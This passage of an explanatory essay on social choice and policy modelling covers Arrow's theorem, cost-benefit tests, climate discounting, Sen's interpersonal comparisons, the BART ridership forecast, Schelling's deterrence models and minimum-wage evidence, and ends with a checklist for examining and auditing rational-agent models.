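- the social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

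Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails the second. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking, but this method fails the last condition. In the encyclopedia's example, with four candidates and three voters, B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter who likes A best then moves B from second place to last, and A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Borda is said to have answered the objection that voters could do this deliberately by saying that he intended his scheme for honest people.

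The theorem still allows majority voting to avoid circles in some cases. An odd number of voters will never go in a circle if the options lie along a line, such as a low, medium or high tax, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and a society may reasonably give one of them up, so some political scientists go too far when they conclude that the will of the people is an illusion. But the theorem does refute the claim that a policy follows from people's preferences alone, because the result also depends on which condition the procedure violates.

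### Three consistent judges

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. The judges decide:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
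| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises and wins if it votes on the conclusion.

The conflict is sharper in another of their examples, in which three workers who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase even though a majority of two to one accepts each claim.

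List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members equally, and decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement. A group can avoid the problem by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, but its members may disagree about which statements are the premises. It can also require near-unanimity, which prevents contradictions but often leaves the group without a decision. With the votes above, a court that required all three judges to agree would reach no decision on the contract, the breach or the liability.

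A minister who consults a panel of economists faces the same choice. She may get one recommendation by asking them to vote on each step of an argument and a different one by asking what they would advise, even if every economist is consistent.

### What the winners could pay the losers

In the 1930s economists looked for a way to judge policies without votes or comparisons of happiness. Their example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain. The repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Roy Harrod argued that one could say the community had gained only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense. According to *Welfare Economics*, Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that there was no need to compare people's happiness, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers.

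In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) welcomed this as a way round Robbins's objection. He compared judging an economy by everyone's satisfaction to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who wants a total has to weight each reading, and he pointed out that equal weights are just one possible choice.

Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to assess roads, dams and regulations, applies Kaldor's test by adding up gains and losses in money. Suppose a new road would save commuters time but bring noise to the people who live beside it. The table shows the most each commuter would pay for it, after its building costs, and the least each resident would accept for the noise, in euros a year:

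| | Commuters | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 300 |
| Income of each | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain or loss of each | +900 | −250 |
| Total | +90,000 | −75,000 |

The road passes by a margin of 15,000 euros, although each commuter would give up only 0.9% of her income for it and each resident would want 1.25% of hers as compensation. It passes because the commuters are richer. If they earned as little as the residents and still gave up 0.9%, their total would be 18,000 euros and the road would fail.

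If each commuter paid 800 euros and the residents shared the money, each resident would receive about 267 euros and everyone would be better off. The test only requires that this be possible. When nobody pays, the analyst has counted a commuter's euro as equal to a resident's, a choice of weights that Hicks wanted to avoid. The road passes only if a commuter's euro counts for more than five sixths as much as a resident's. Pareto had seen the difference between possible and actual compensation in 1894. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that, contrary to what some economists believe, he wanted compensation to count only if it is paid.

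Defenders answer that people who lose from one project will gain from another. That is plausible if gains are distributed at random, but the test favours whoever can pay more, so poorer people may lose repeatedly. A better defence is that a government can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by refusing useful roads, though the residents then need some assurance that it will do so.

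A policy and its repeal can both pass the test, a contradiction that the economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941. Suppose a baker has two loaves and a dairy farmer has one cheese. A new policy would leave the baker with one loaf and the farmer with two cheeses. Both prefer one of each to two of the same. The policy passes because the farmer could give the baker a cheese, leaving the baker better off than before and the farmer no worse off. Once the policy is in force, its repeal also passes, because the baker would have two loaves again and could give one to the farmer. The farmer would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and the baker would be no worse off than under the policy. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that the test is best regarded as one of economic efficiency, with extra precautions against such contradictions.

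### A loss in a hundred years

Future generations can neither vote nor say what they would pay. Economists who study climate policy weigh those generations' losses with climate-economy models, which combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. They estimate how much production will add to emissions, how far the emissions will warm the earth and how much the warming will reduce later production. They then compare the damage from another tonne of carbon dioxide with the cost of avoiding that emission.

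Most of the damage comes decades later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which she reduces the value of later gains and losses. Economists often calculate it with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928:

*r = δ + η × g*.

Here *δ* (delta) is the discount rate applied to future welfare merely because it comes later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The weight on inequality, *η* (eta), determines how quickly an extra euro loses value as people become richer. If *η* is 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. With continuous discounting, the present value of a loss *t* years ahead is the loss multiplied by *e^(−rt)*.

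Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, used a rate of roughly 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the first climate-economy models, used roughly 5.5%. The table moves from Stern's figures to Nordhaus's one step at a time, for a loss of a million euros in a century:

| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 247,000 |
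| With Nordhaus's *δ* | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 61,000 |
| With his *η* as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 17,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 4,100 |

Stern gives the same loss about sixty times as much weight as Nordhaus does. Each step from Stern's figure to Nordhaus's cuts the loss's value to roughly a quarter, and only the last step reflects a disagreement about a forecast.

Stern thought a person's welfare should not count less because she is born later. He set *δ* at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Ramsey had likewise called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Nordhaus replied that a government should not impose its own ethics, and chose *δ* and *η* so that the discount rate matched the returns people get on real investments.

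Deciding to follow those returns is a value judgement, even though the returns themselves are facts. The returns reflect how people now alive save for themselves and their families, and as Sen argued in "Rational Fools", people's choices need not express their view of what ought to be done.

Defenders of market rates have a stronger argument. At 5.5%, an investment of 4,100 euros grows to a million in a century, so spending 247,000 now to prevent a loss of a million then seems wasteful. The argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and every government for a hundred years leaves it alone. Otherwise the people who suffer the damage receive nothing, like the residents beside the road.

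A high *η*, which gives more weight to poorer people, favours the present here because Stern and Nordhaus both assumed that later generations would be richer. If incomes instead fell by 0.5% a year, Stern's *δ* and Nordhaus's *η* would give a discount rate of −0.9%, and a loss of a million 100 years from now would count today as about 2.5 million.

### How much damage warming does

The formulas that the models use to convert warming into lost output are less conspicuous than the discount rate, which everyone can see and argue about. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the American economist Robert Pindyck called most of these formulas "completely made up" and judged the models close to useless for deciding policy.

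In the 2016 version of Nordhaus's model, warming of *T* degrees reduces output by 0.236 × *T*² per cent. The loss is 2.1% at three degrees and 8.5% at six. A formula with a cube instead of a square could give the same loss at three degrees but 17% at six, and no modern economy has experienced six degrees of warming, so we have no direct evidence of which is right. Pindyck still saw a case for government action, and thought the best reason for it was the chance of a catastrophe, about which the models provide little information.

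Economists have since used much more data, but their estimates remain far apart. In a 2024 paper, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss from three degrees of warming at 3.1% of output. The same year, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one degree lowers world output by 12%. Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, also writing in 2024, projected a 19% loss of income within 26 years. *Nature* published their study but retracted it in December 2025, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results.

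Experts agree more about discounting. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts and reported in 2018 that more than three quarters found a long-run rate of 2% acceptable. At that rate, a loss of a million a century from now counts as about 135,000 today. The experts still disagreed about how to justify the figure, and most of those who recommended a rate did not get it from the simple formula.

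### Putting comparisons back

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces much of the trouble with public decisions to information that economists discarded in the 1930s. After accepting Robbins's argument, they knew how each person ranked the options but could not say who was badly off or who had most to lose. Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on this restriction.

Suppose the three villagers' welfare under each option could be measured on a common scale, with each villager ranking the options exactly as before:

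| | Clinic | Bus | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Baker | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Farmer | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Lowest | 1 | 5 | 4 |

With these figures, there is no longer a circle. A utilitarian adds them up for each option and ranks the clinic first. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person, as the American philosopher John Rawls did, compares each option's lowest figure and ranks the bus first. The village still has to choose between these principles.

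Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough to make a public decision. Expected utility theory provides a measure of that strength, but the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. If an economist divides all the weaver's figures by four, the new figures describe her preferences just as well, but the totals become 11, 14.25 and 14, and the bus wins. Sen proved that Arrow's problem remains unless people's welfare can be compared.

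The comparison need not be exact. The clinic keeps the highest total as long as one unit on the weaver's scale is worth more than about 71% of a unit on the others'. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen gave the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We don't need to measure anyone's happiness precisely to judge that the other Romans lost more than the emperor gained. Robbins could answer that this is still a moral judgement. But almost everybody would accept it, and governments need such judgements whenever they decide who should receive help.

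Voters could also grade each option as good, acceptable or poor instead of ranking it. The village could then compare the middle grade for each option, a method that can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Arrow himself acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But a problem like Arrow's returns if voters can mean quite different things by the same grade.

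### Making the choice visible

Robbins thought economics was useful because it could not choose for people. It lets them choose knowing what they are giving up, and shows them which aims they cannot achieve together. He wrote that most people who consider a tariff on food think only of the farmers it protects, and need an economist to trace its other effects.

The discounting formula can also show what ethical principles imply. Partha Dasgupta, a British economist, tested Stern's values by asking how much a society that followed them should save. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year, it should save 97.5% of its income. Stern's supporters replied that the figure is much lower in an economy with technical progress. Both sides could see what they disagreed about, which is harder when someone says only that we owe a great deal to our descendants.

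An adviser who writes down her values can also check whether she applies them consistently. If she sets *η* at 2 because later generations will be richer, she should explain why she does not use the same value for the road. The commuters earn five times as much as the residents, so a resident's euro would count for 25 times as much as a commuter's, and the road would fail the cost-benefit test.

Sen adds that informal reasoning could hardly have revealed Arrow's theorem, because each condition looks harmless on its own. His work alternates between proofs and chapters in ordinary language so that the public, and not only mathematicians, can see the value choices involved.

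How easily readers can see the value judgement in an analysis depends on what the analyst publishes. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, using discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively. Readers can see from these figures how much the estimate depends on the rate. In May 2025 the White House told federal agencies to stop putting a price on this damage except where the law requires it. An agency that adds up a rule's costs and benefits without that price in effect values the damage at zero.

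## How to examine a rational-agent model before relying on it

An official who can't follow the mathematics of a rational-agent model can still find out how far to trust advice based on it. She can get an idea of what to look for from two famous uses of such models, forecasting train ridership and reasoning about nuclear threats.

### A forecast for a railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s San Francisco was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Transport planners then relied mostly on gravity models, which treat traffic between two districts like the attraction between two planets. Traffic increases with the districts' size and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, the American economist Daniel McFadden (2002) recalls that planners could not use these models to predict the effects of a new railway.

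He started from individual commuters instead. Each commuter gets some utility from each way of travelling and chooses the one with the most. An economist can calculate part of this utility from costs and travel times. She cannot observe the rest, such as a dislike of crowds, so she can predict only the probability of each choice. Under a convenient assumption about how the hidden part varies, the probability that a commuter chooses option *i* is

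*e^(V(i)) ÷ (the sum of e^V for all the options)*,

where *V* is the part of the utility that the economist can calculate.

In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Kenneth Train (1977) estimated *V* from the choices 771 workers made before BART opened. Ten extra minutes of walking a day, for example, halved the odds that a worker would take the bus instead of driving alone. To forecast BART's share, Train used BART's costs and travel times but otherwise treated it like a bus.

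McFadden reports that his team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, and that in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. Train's comparison is less flattering:

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
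| BART, taking a car or bus to the station | 4.8% | 6.1% |

This model put BART's total share at 12.3%, nearer to the official forecast than to the actual 6.8%. McFadden's 6.3% and 6.2% match a second comparison in Train's paper, for which Train removed the option of walking to BART and the four people in his sample who had chosen it. Nobody could have known to remove this option before the railway opened.

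Train looked for the cause of the error in the formula, which implies that a new option takes customers from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Her chance of taking a bus should stay at a half, but the formula gives each option one third, which raises it to two thirds. Train tried two models without this flaw, but they still overestimated the use of public transport by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the original.

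He tentatively concluded that something about walking to BART deterred people, and that no data on buses could have revealed it. His figures for walks to bus stops were also too low, because he had taken them from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines. McFadden wrote that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

Still, researchers could see within a few years where the model had failed, and transport planners in many cities now use models of this kind. But having better methods available did not guarantee better forecasts. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded American rail projects, whose forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

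### Threats of a war that nobody wants

The American economist Thomas Schelling applied game theory to nuclear deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He assumed that each side calculates its advantage from a consistent set of values. He thought this assumption was useful for building theory, and left it to later judgement whether the results would be a good approximation or a caricature.

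A threat to start a nuclear war over a small provocation is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a government can more credibly threaten to let the risk of war rise. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, she won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, she has a reason to row, because he may tip it over by accident.

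Schelling also analysed how mutual suspicion could start a war, in a model he had first presented in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5, so both prefer peace. But each side also has a probability *p* of attacking through madness or by mistake after it has decided not to. If the other side has decided not to attack, the expected payoffs are:

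- (1 − *p*)² for deciding not to attack, because the possible gain from one side's mistake cancels the possible loss from the other's;
- 0.5 × (1 − *p*) for attacking.

When *p* is 20%, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so neither side attacks. When *p* is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. Their decisions change at 50%. Schelling had wondered whether each side's fear of the other's fear would gradually build up. In this model, this fear either leaves both decisions unchanged or makes both sides attack.

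The turning point depends on the advantage of surprise. If the attacker gains 0.9 and the victim loses 0.9, holding back is better only when *p* is below 10%. This is a good argument for protecting missiles so well that striking first achieves little, and even for wanting the enemy's missiles to be safe from attack. But Schelling chose his payoffs for illustration, and nobody could measure the real ones.

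### The strategists' critics

*Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2017) names Anatol Rapoport, one of the most prominent game theorists of the time, among those who objected. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport argued that strategists could not learn the probability of nuclear war from past frequencies, so the numbers in their calculations were only their own opinions. He also feared that a government that always plans for a ruthless enemy will help create one.

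Schelling asked pairs of people to divide 100 dollars without communicating. They kept the money only if their divisions matched, and most chose equal shares. Schelling thought that hostile governments might likewise reach unspoken agreements, such as not using nuclear weapons in a limited war. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), Philip Green objected that these players shared a culture, had little or nothing at stake and were not enemies. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch made players hostile in similar experiments, he tentatively reached the opposite conclusion to Schelling's.

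Green also pointed out that deterrence theory requires most decision-makers in every nuclear power to act rationally most of the time and to pursue the particular ends it assigns them. He called this assumption "heroic". He was right that Schelling's experiments could not support conclusions about governments. His wider charge, that the strategists were only describing policies they already favoured, is less fair when applied to the model of surprise attack, because anyone can check what follows from its payoffs and try different ones.

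In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways, each of which accounts for something the others miss. The first treats each government as a single rational actor. The second treats it as a set of organisations following routines, which helps to explain why Soviet troops built their missile sites in a pattern that American analysts recognised from photographs. The third treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials.

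The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, which is consistent with Schelling's theory of shared risk. But President Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev may have been accepting a trade. During the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission. This supports both Schelling's view that leaders do not fully control events and his critics' fear that a policy of raising risks could end in disaster.

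The absence of nuclear war since then does not settle the argument either. The chance of avoiding nuclear war through five crises would be 95% if each carried a 1% risk, and still 59% if each carried a 10% risk. Schelling himself made a similar point when he wrote that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

| | BART | Nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Surveys of hundreds of commuters | A few crises |
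| Repetition | Similar choices every working day | Each crisis is different |
| Feedback | Clear within a few years | Peace fits several explanations |
| Cost of a serious error | Wasted money and empty trains | Possibly millions of lives |

A strategist can still use Schelling's model to notice ways a war could start, but she has no comparable basis for using it to estimate how likely a war is.

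### One minimum wage, two predictions

Most public questions fall between these two cases. In 1953, Friedman argued that disinterested people disagree about policy mostly because they predict different consequences, and he used the minimum wage as an example. He thought both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predicted that the law would reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by destroying jobs. He thought agreeing about the consequences would do much to help them agree about the law.

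Suppose 100 people in a town work for 10 euros an hour, and the government introduces a minimum wage of 11.

If many employers compete for these workers, each can hire as many as it wants at the going wage. Together they hire until the last worker adds as much to revenue as he costs. Suppose the *n*th worker adds 20 − 0.1*n* euros an hour. The hundredth adds 10 euros and the ninetieth adds 11, so when the wage rises from 10 euros to 11, employers keep 90 workers and dismiss ten.

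Now suppose a mill is the only employer and has to pay *n*/10 euros an hour to attract *n* workers. Suppose also that the *n*th worker brings in 30 − 0.1*n* euros an hour. To hire a 101st worker, the mill would have to pay him 10.10 euros an hour and give the other hundred an extra 10 cents each, so he would cost 10.10 + 100 × 0.10 = 20.10 euros an hour. He would bring in only 19.90, so the mill stops at 100.

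With the minimum wage, the mill has to pay everyone 11 euros whether it expands or not, so another worker costs only 11 euros and brings in about 19. It hires everyone willing to work for 11 euros, which is 110 people.

| | Jobs with many employers | Jobs with one employer |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum of 11 euros | 90 | 110 |
| Minimum of 15 euros | 50 | 150 |
| Minimum of 25 euros | 0 | 50 |

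In both models, employers maximise profit and workers take a job if it pays enough for them, so evidence that people are less rational than this does not show which prediction is better. The most important assumption here is the structure of the market. An employer with competitors can still have some of the mill's power, because workers who find it hard to change jobs will often stay even if a rival pays slightly more.

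### What happened when minimum wages rose

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise. In 1994 they reported the average number of staff per restaurant, counting part-time workers as half:

| | Before | After | Change |
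|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

New Jersey's restaurants gained about 2.8 jobs each relative to Pennsylvania's. Most of that difference comes from job losses in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on assuming that New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have lost jobs too. David Neumark and William Wascher reported in 2000 that payroll records showed New Jersey losing jobs relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government payroll data that showed little or no effect on employment.

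Card and Krueger also found that meal prices rose more in New Jersey. This is hard to reconcile with the simple one-employer model, because restaurants that hire more people to sell more meals should have to lower their prices.

Doruk Cengiz and colleagues (2019) studied 138 minimum-wage increases in American states between 1979 and 2016. For each, they compared the number of jobs that disappeared below the new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it. Over five years the two numbers were about equal, so pay rose without a noticeable loss of low-wage jobs. The highest minimums in the study were about 59% of the median wage, so it provides little evidence about much higher ones.

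In a 2024 review of 72 studies, Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer found that a minimum-wage increase that raises affected workers' pay by 10% typically reduces their employment by about 1.3%. David Neumark, still the best-known dissenter, reported with Peter Shirley in 2022 that 79% of the American studies they reviewed found job losses, with the clearest evidence for teenagers and less educated workers. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because most studies can find job losses even if the typical loss is small.

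California provided a harder test in April 2024, when it introduced a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains. Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the law had reduced the industry's employment by roughly 3%, or about 18,000 jobs. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found no job losses. As in New Jersey, the dispute is largely about what would have happened without the law.

In a 2024 study of American shops, José Azar and colleagues tested the assumption about market structure more directly. They found that higher minimum wages reduced employment where many employers competed for workers. The losses shrank as the number of competing employers fell, and became gains where there were very few. An economist would expect this pattern if each of the two models described some places and not others.

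Friedman said his claim about policy disputes was factual and that evidence could refute it. Victor Fuchs, Krueger and James Poterba asked economists at leading American universities for their estimates, values and views on policy. They reported in 1998 that these policy views were more closely related to the economists' values than to their estimates. This counts against Friedman's claim, though he was writing about citizens in general.

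### The examination

The minimum wage example suggests eight steps for examining any rational-agent model:

1. State the conclusion and what someone will use it for. "Minimum wages destroy jobs" is too vague to guide a decision. A council could use, and later check, the prediction that a minimum of 11 euros will cost this town between 5 and 15 jobs within two years.

2. List the premises, including any that the economist left unstated. The competitive model assumes that employers obey the law and that workers know what other jobs pay. By Adams's theorem, small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

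3. Ask what each false premise is for. The economist should say, before she sees the results, whether it is a negligibility, domain or heuristic assumption in Musgrave's terms.

4. Change the premises one at a time. Suppose competing employers do not maximise profit but add a fixed margin to their costs. If wages make up 30% of those costs, a 10% rise in wages raises prices by 3%. Customers buy less and some jobs disappear, so the prediction keeps its direction. Replacing the competing employers with a single mill reverses it.

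5. Build a rival model that gives a different answer. It should fit the known facts as well as the original does. A person who dislikes the original conclusion is often the best one to try.

6. Look for evidence on which the models disagree. Both models of the town fit 100 jobs at 10 euros. But if an employer cuts pay by 1%, it loses all its workers under perfect competition, whereas the mill loses only 1% of them. Studies of how workers respond to pay generally find that employers lose some of them but far from all.

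7. Publish a forecast and check it. The comparison should include a naive forecast, such as no change, as measures of completeness do. Governments can make checking easier by acting in stages. Britain's Low Pay Commission, for instance, recommends new minimum wages each year after reviewing the effects of earlier ones.

8. Say who bears the cost if the model is wrong. Suppose a law raises the pay of 1,000 people from 10 to 11 euros an hour. If 13 of them lose their jobs, the others gain 987 euros an hour in total and the 13 lose 130. If 100 lose their jobs, the others gain 900 and the 100 lose 1,000. Either way, the people who lose are not the ones who gain, and the economist who made the forecast keeps her job.

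Which premise matters depends on the question. Chu (2017), in *‘Homo Economicus’ Reconsidered*, reports a lecture on pensions in which the economist Peter Diamond cited a survey of American baby boomers. Almost 80% of the sample got a simple question about compound interest wrong. An official designing a pension should therefore look first at what a model assumes about people's ability to calculate, an assumption that made little difference to the minimum-wage question.

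A nuclear strategist can list her premises and build rival models, but she has little evidence for choosing between the models and cannot wait for a forecast to fail. She has to give much more weight to the harm each possible mistake would cause.

### Choosing among many models

The economist Dani Rodrik argues in *Economics Rules* (2015) that economists should keep a large collection of models and choose the one that suits the case. On this view, neither the competitive model nor the single-employer model is the true theory of labour markets. In the interview *Why Economists Do It With Models, Explains Dani Rodrik* (Cloud Y, 2018), he applies the same reasoning to recessions when he discusses macroeconomists' search for a "one true model" of the business cycle.

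Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. To judge whether a model fits a town, an economist should check whether its critical assumptions hold there, whether its mechanism is at work, and whether its main prediction comes true. She should also check whether its side effects occur, such as the fall in meal prices that the single-employer model implies.

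This is better advice than using one model everywhere, but following it takes judgement, and an economist with enough models can usually find one that supports the policy she already wants. By checking her models she may discover that she chose badly among them, but she will not learn what a better model would look like if nobody has built it.

### Results that survive a change of assumptions

Economists often defend a result by deriving it again from different assumptions, a practice that Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni called robustness analysis in 2010. They distinguished a model's main causal assumptions from those that economists add only to make the mathematics manageable. If a conclusion survives when economists replace the mathematical assumptions with others, it probably does not depend on those particular false ones.

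In the competitive model, for example, the value of an extra worker falls along a straight line. If an economist replaces the line with any other downward-sloping curve, a minimum wage above the market wage still never creates jobs. The result is robust to the shape of the curve, but it is wrong about the town with one mill, because every version of the model assumes that employers can hire all the workers they want at the going wage.

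Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that economists can rarely replace all of a model's false assumptions, and that the models they compare share too many assumptions to count as independent evidence. Agreement among such models may suggest a hypothesis about the world, but it does not confirm one.

They are right about confirmation, but the analysis is more useful when a result fails it. If replacing the line with a curve made the predicted job losses disappear, an official would know not to rely on the prediction until someone had found out which shape was closer to the facts.

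### Auditing a model and its use

Changing assumptions one at a time can also miss what happens when several are wrong together. For example, the planner's conclusion that workers could reach the new factory still holds if she removes either the road or the railway from her assumptions, but not if she removes both.

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that changing a model's uncertain inputs one at a time misses a rapidly growing share of their possible combinations as inputs are added. If two inputs can each vary within a range, their combinations form a square. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time stays inside the largest circle that fits in the square, and that circle covers 79% of the square. For ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only about 0.25% of the space. Saltelli and Annoni recommended varying all the inputs together.

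In 2013 Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which also examines how people produce a model and use it. An auditor asks, among other things:

- whether the mathematics helps with the problem or mainly impresses the audience;
- which assumptions the modellers made without stating them;
- whether anyone has understated the uncertainty to make a policy look safe, or exaggerated it to delay one;
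- whether the model answers the question that matters to the people affected.

Someone auditing a minimum wage study might notice that it counts jobs but not hours. If employers respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting everyone's hours, the number of jobs may stay the same while some workers earn less per week.

An audit covers more than a robustness test, but no auditor can test for something that nobody involved has imagined, like the farmer's beetle. An audit's usefulness also depends on who uses it. Every model contains assumptions that someone can question, so a firm that opposes a regulation can keep asking for another audit.
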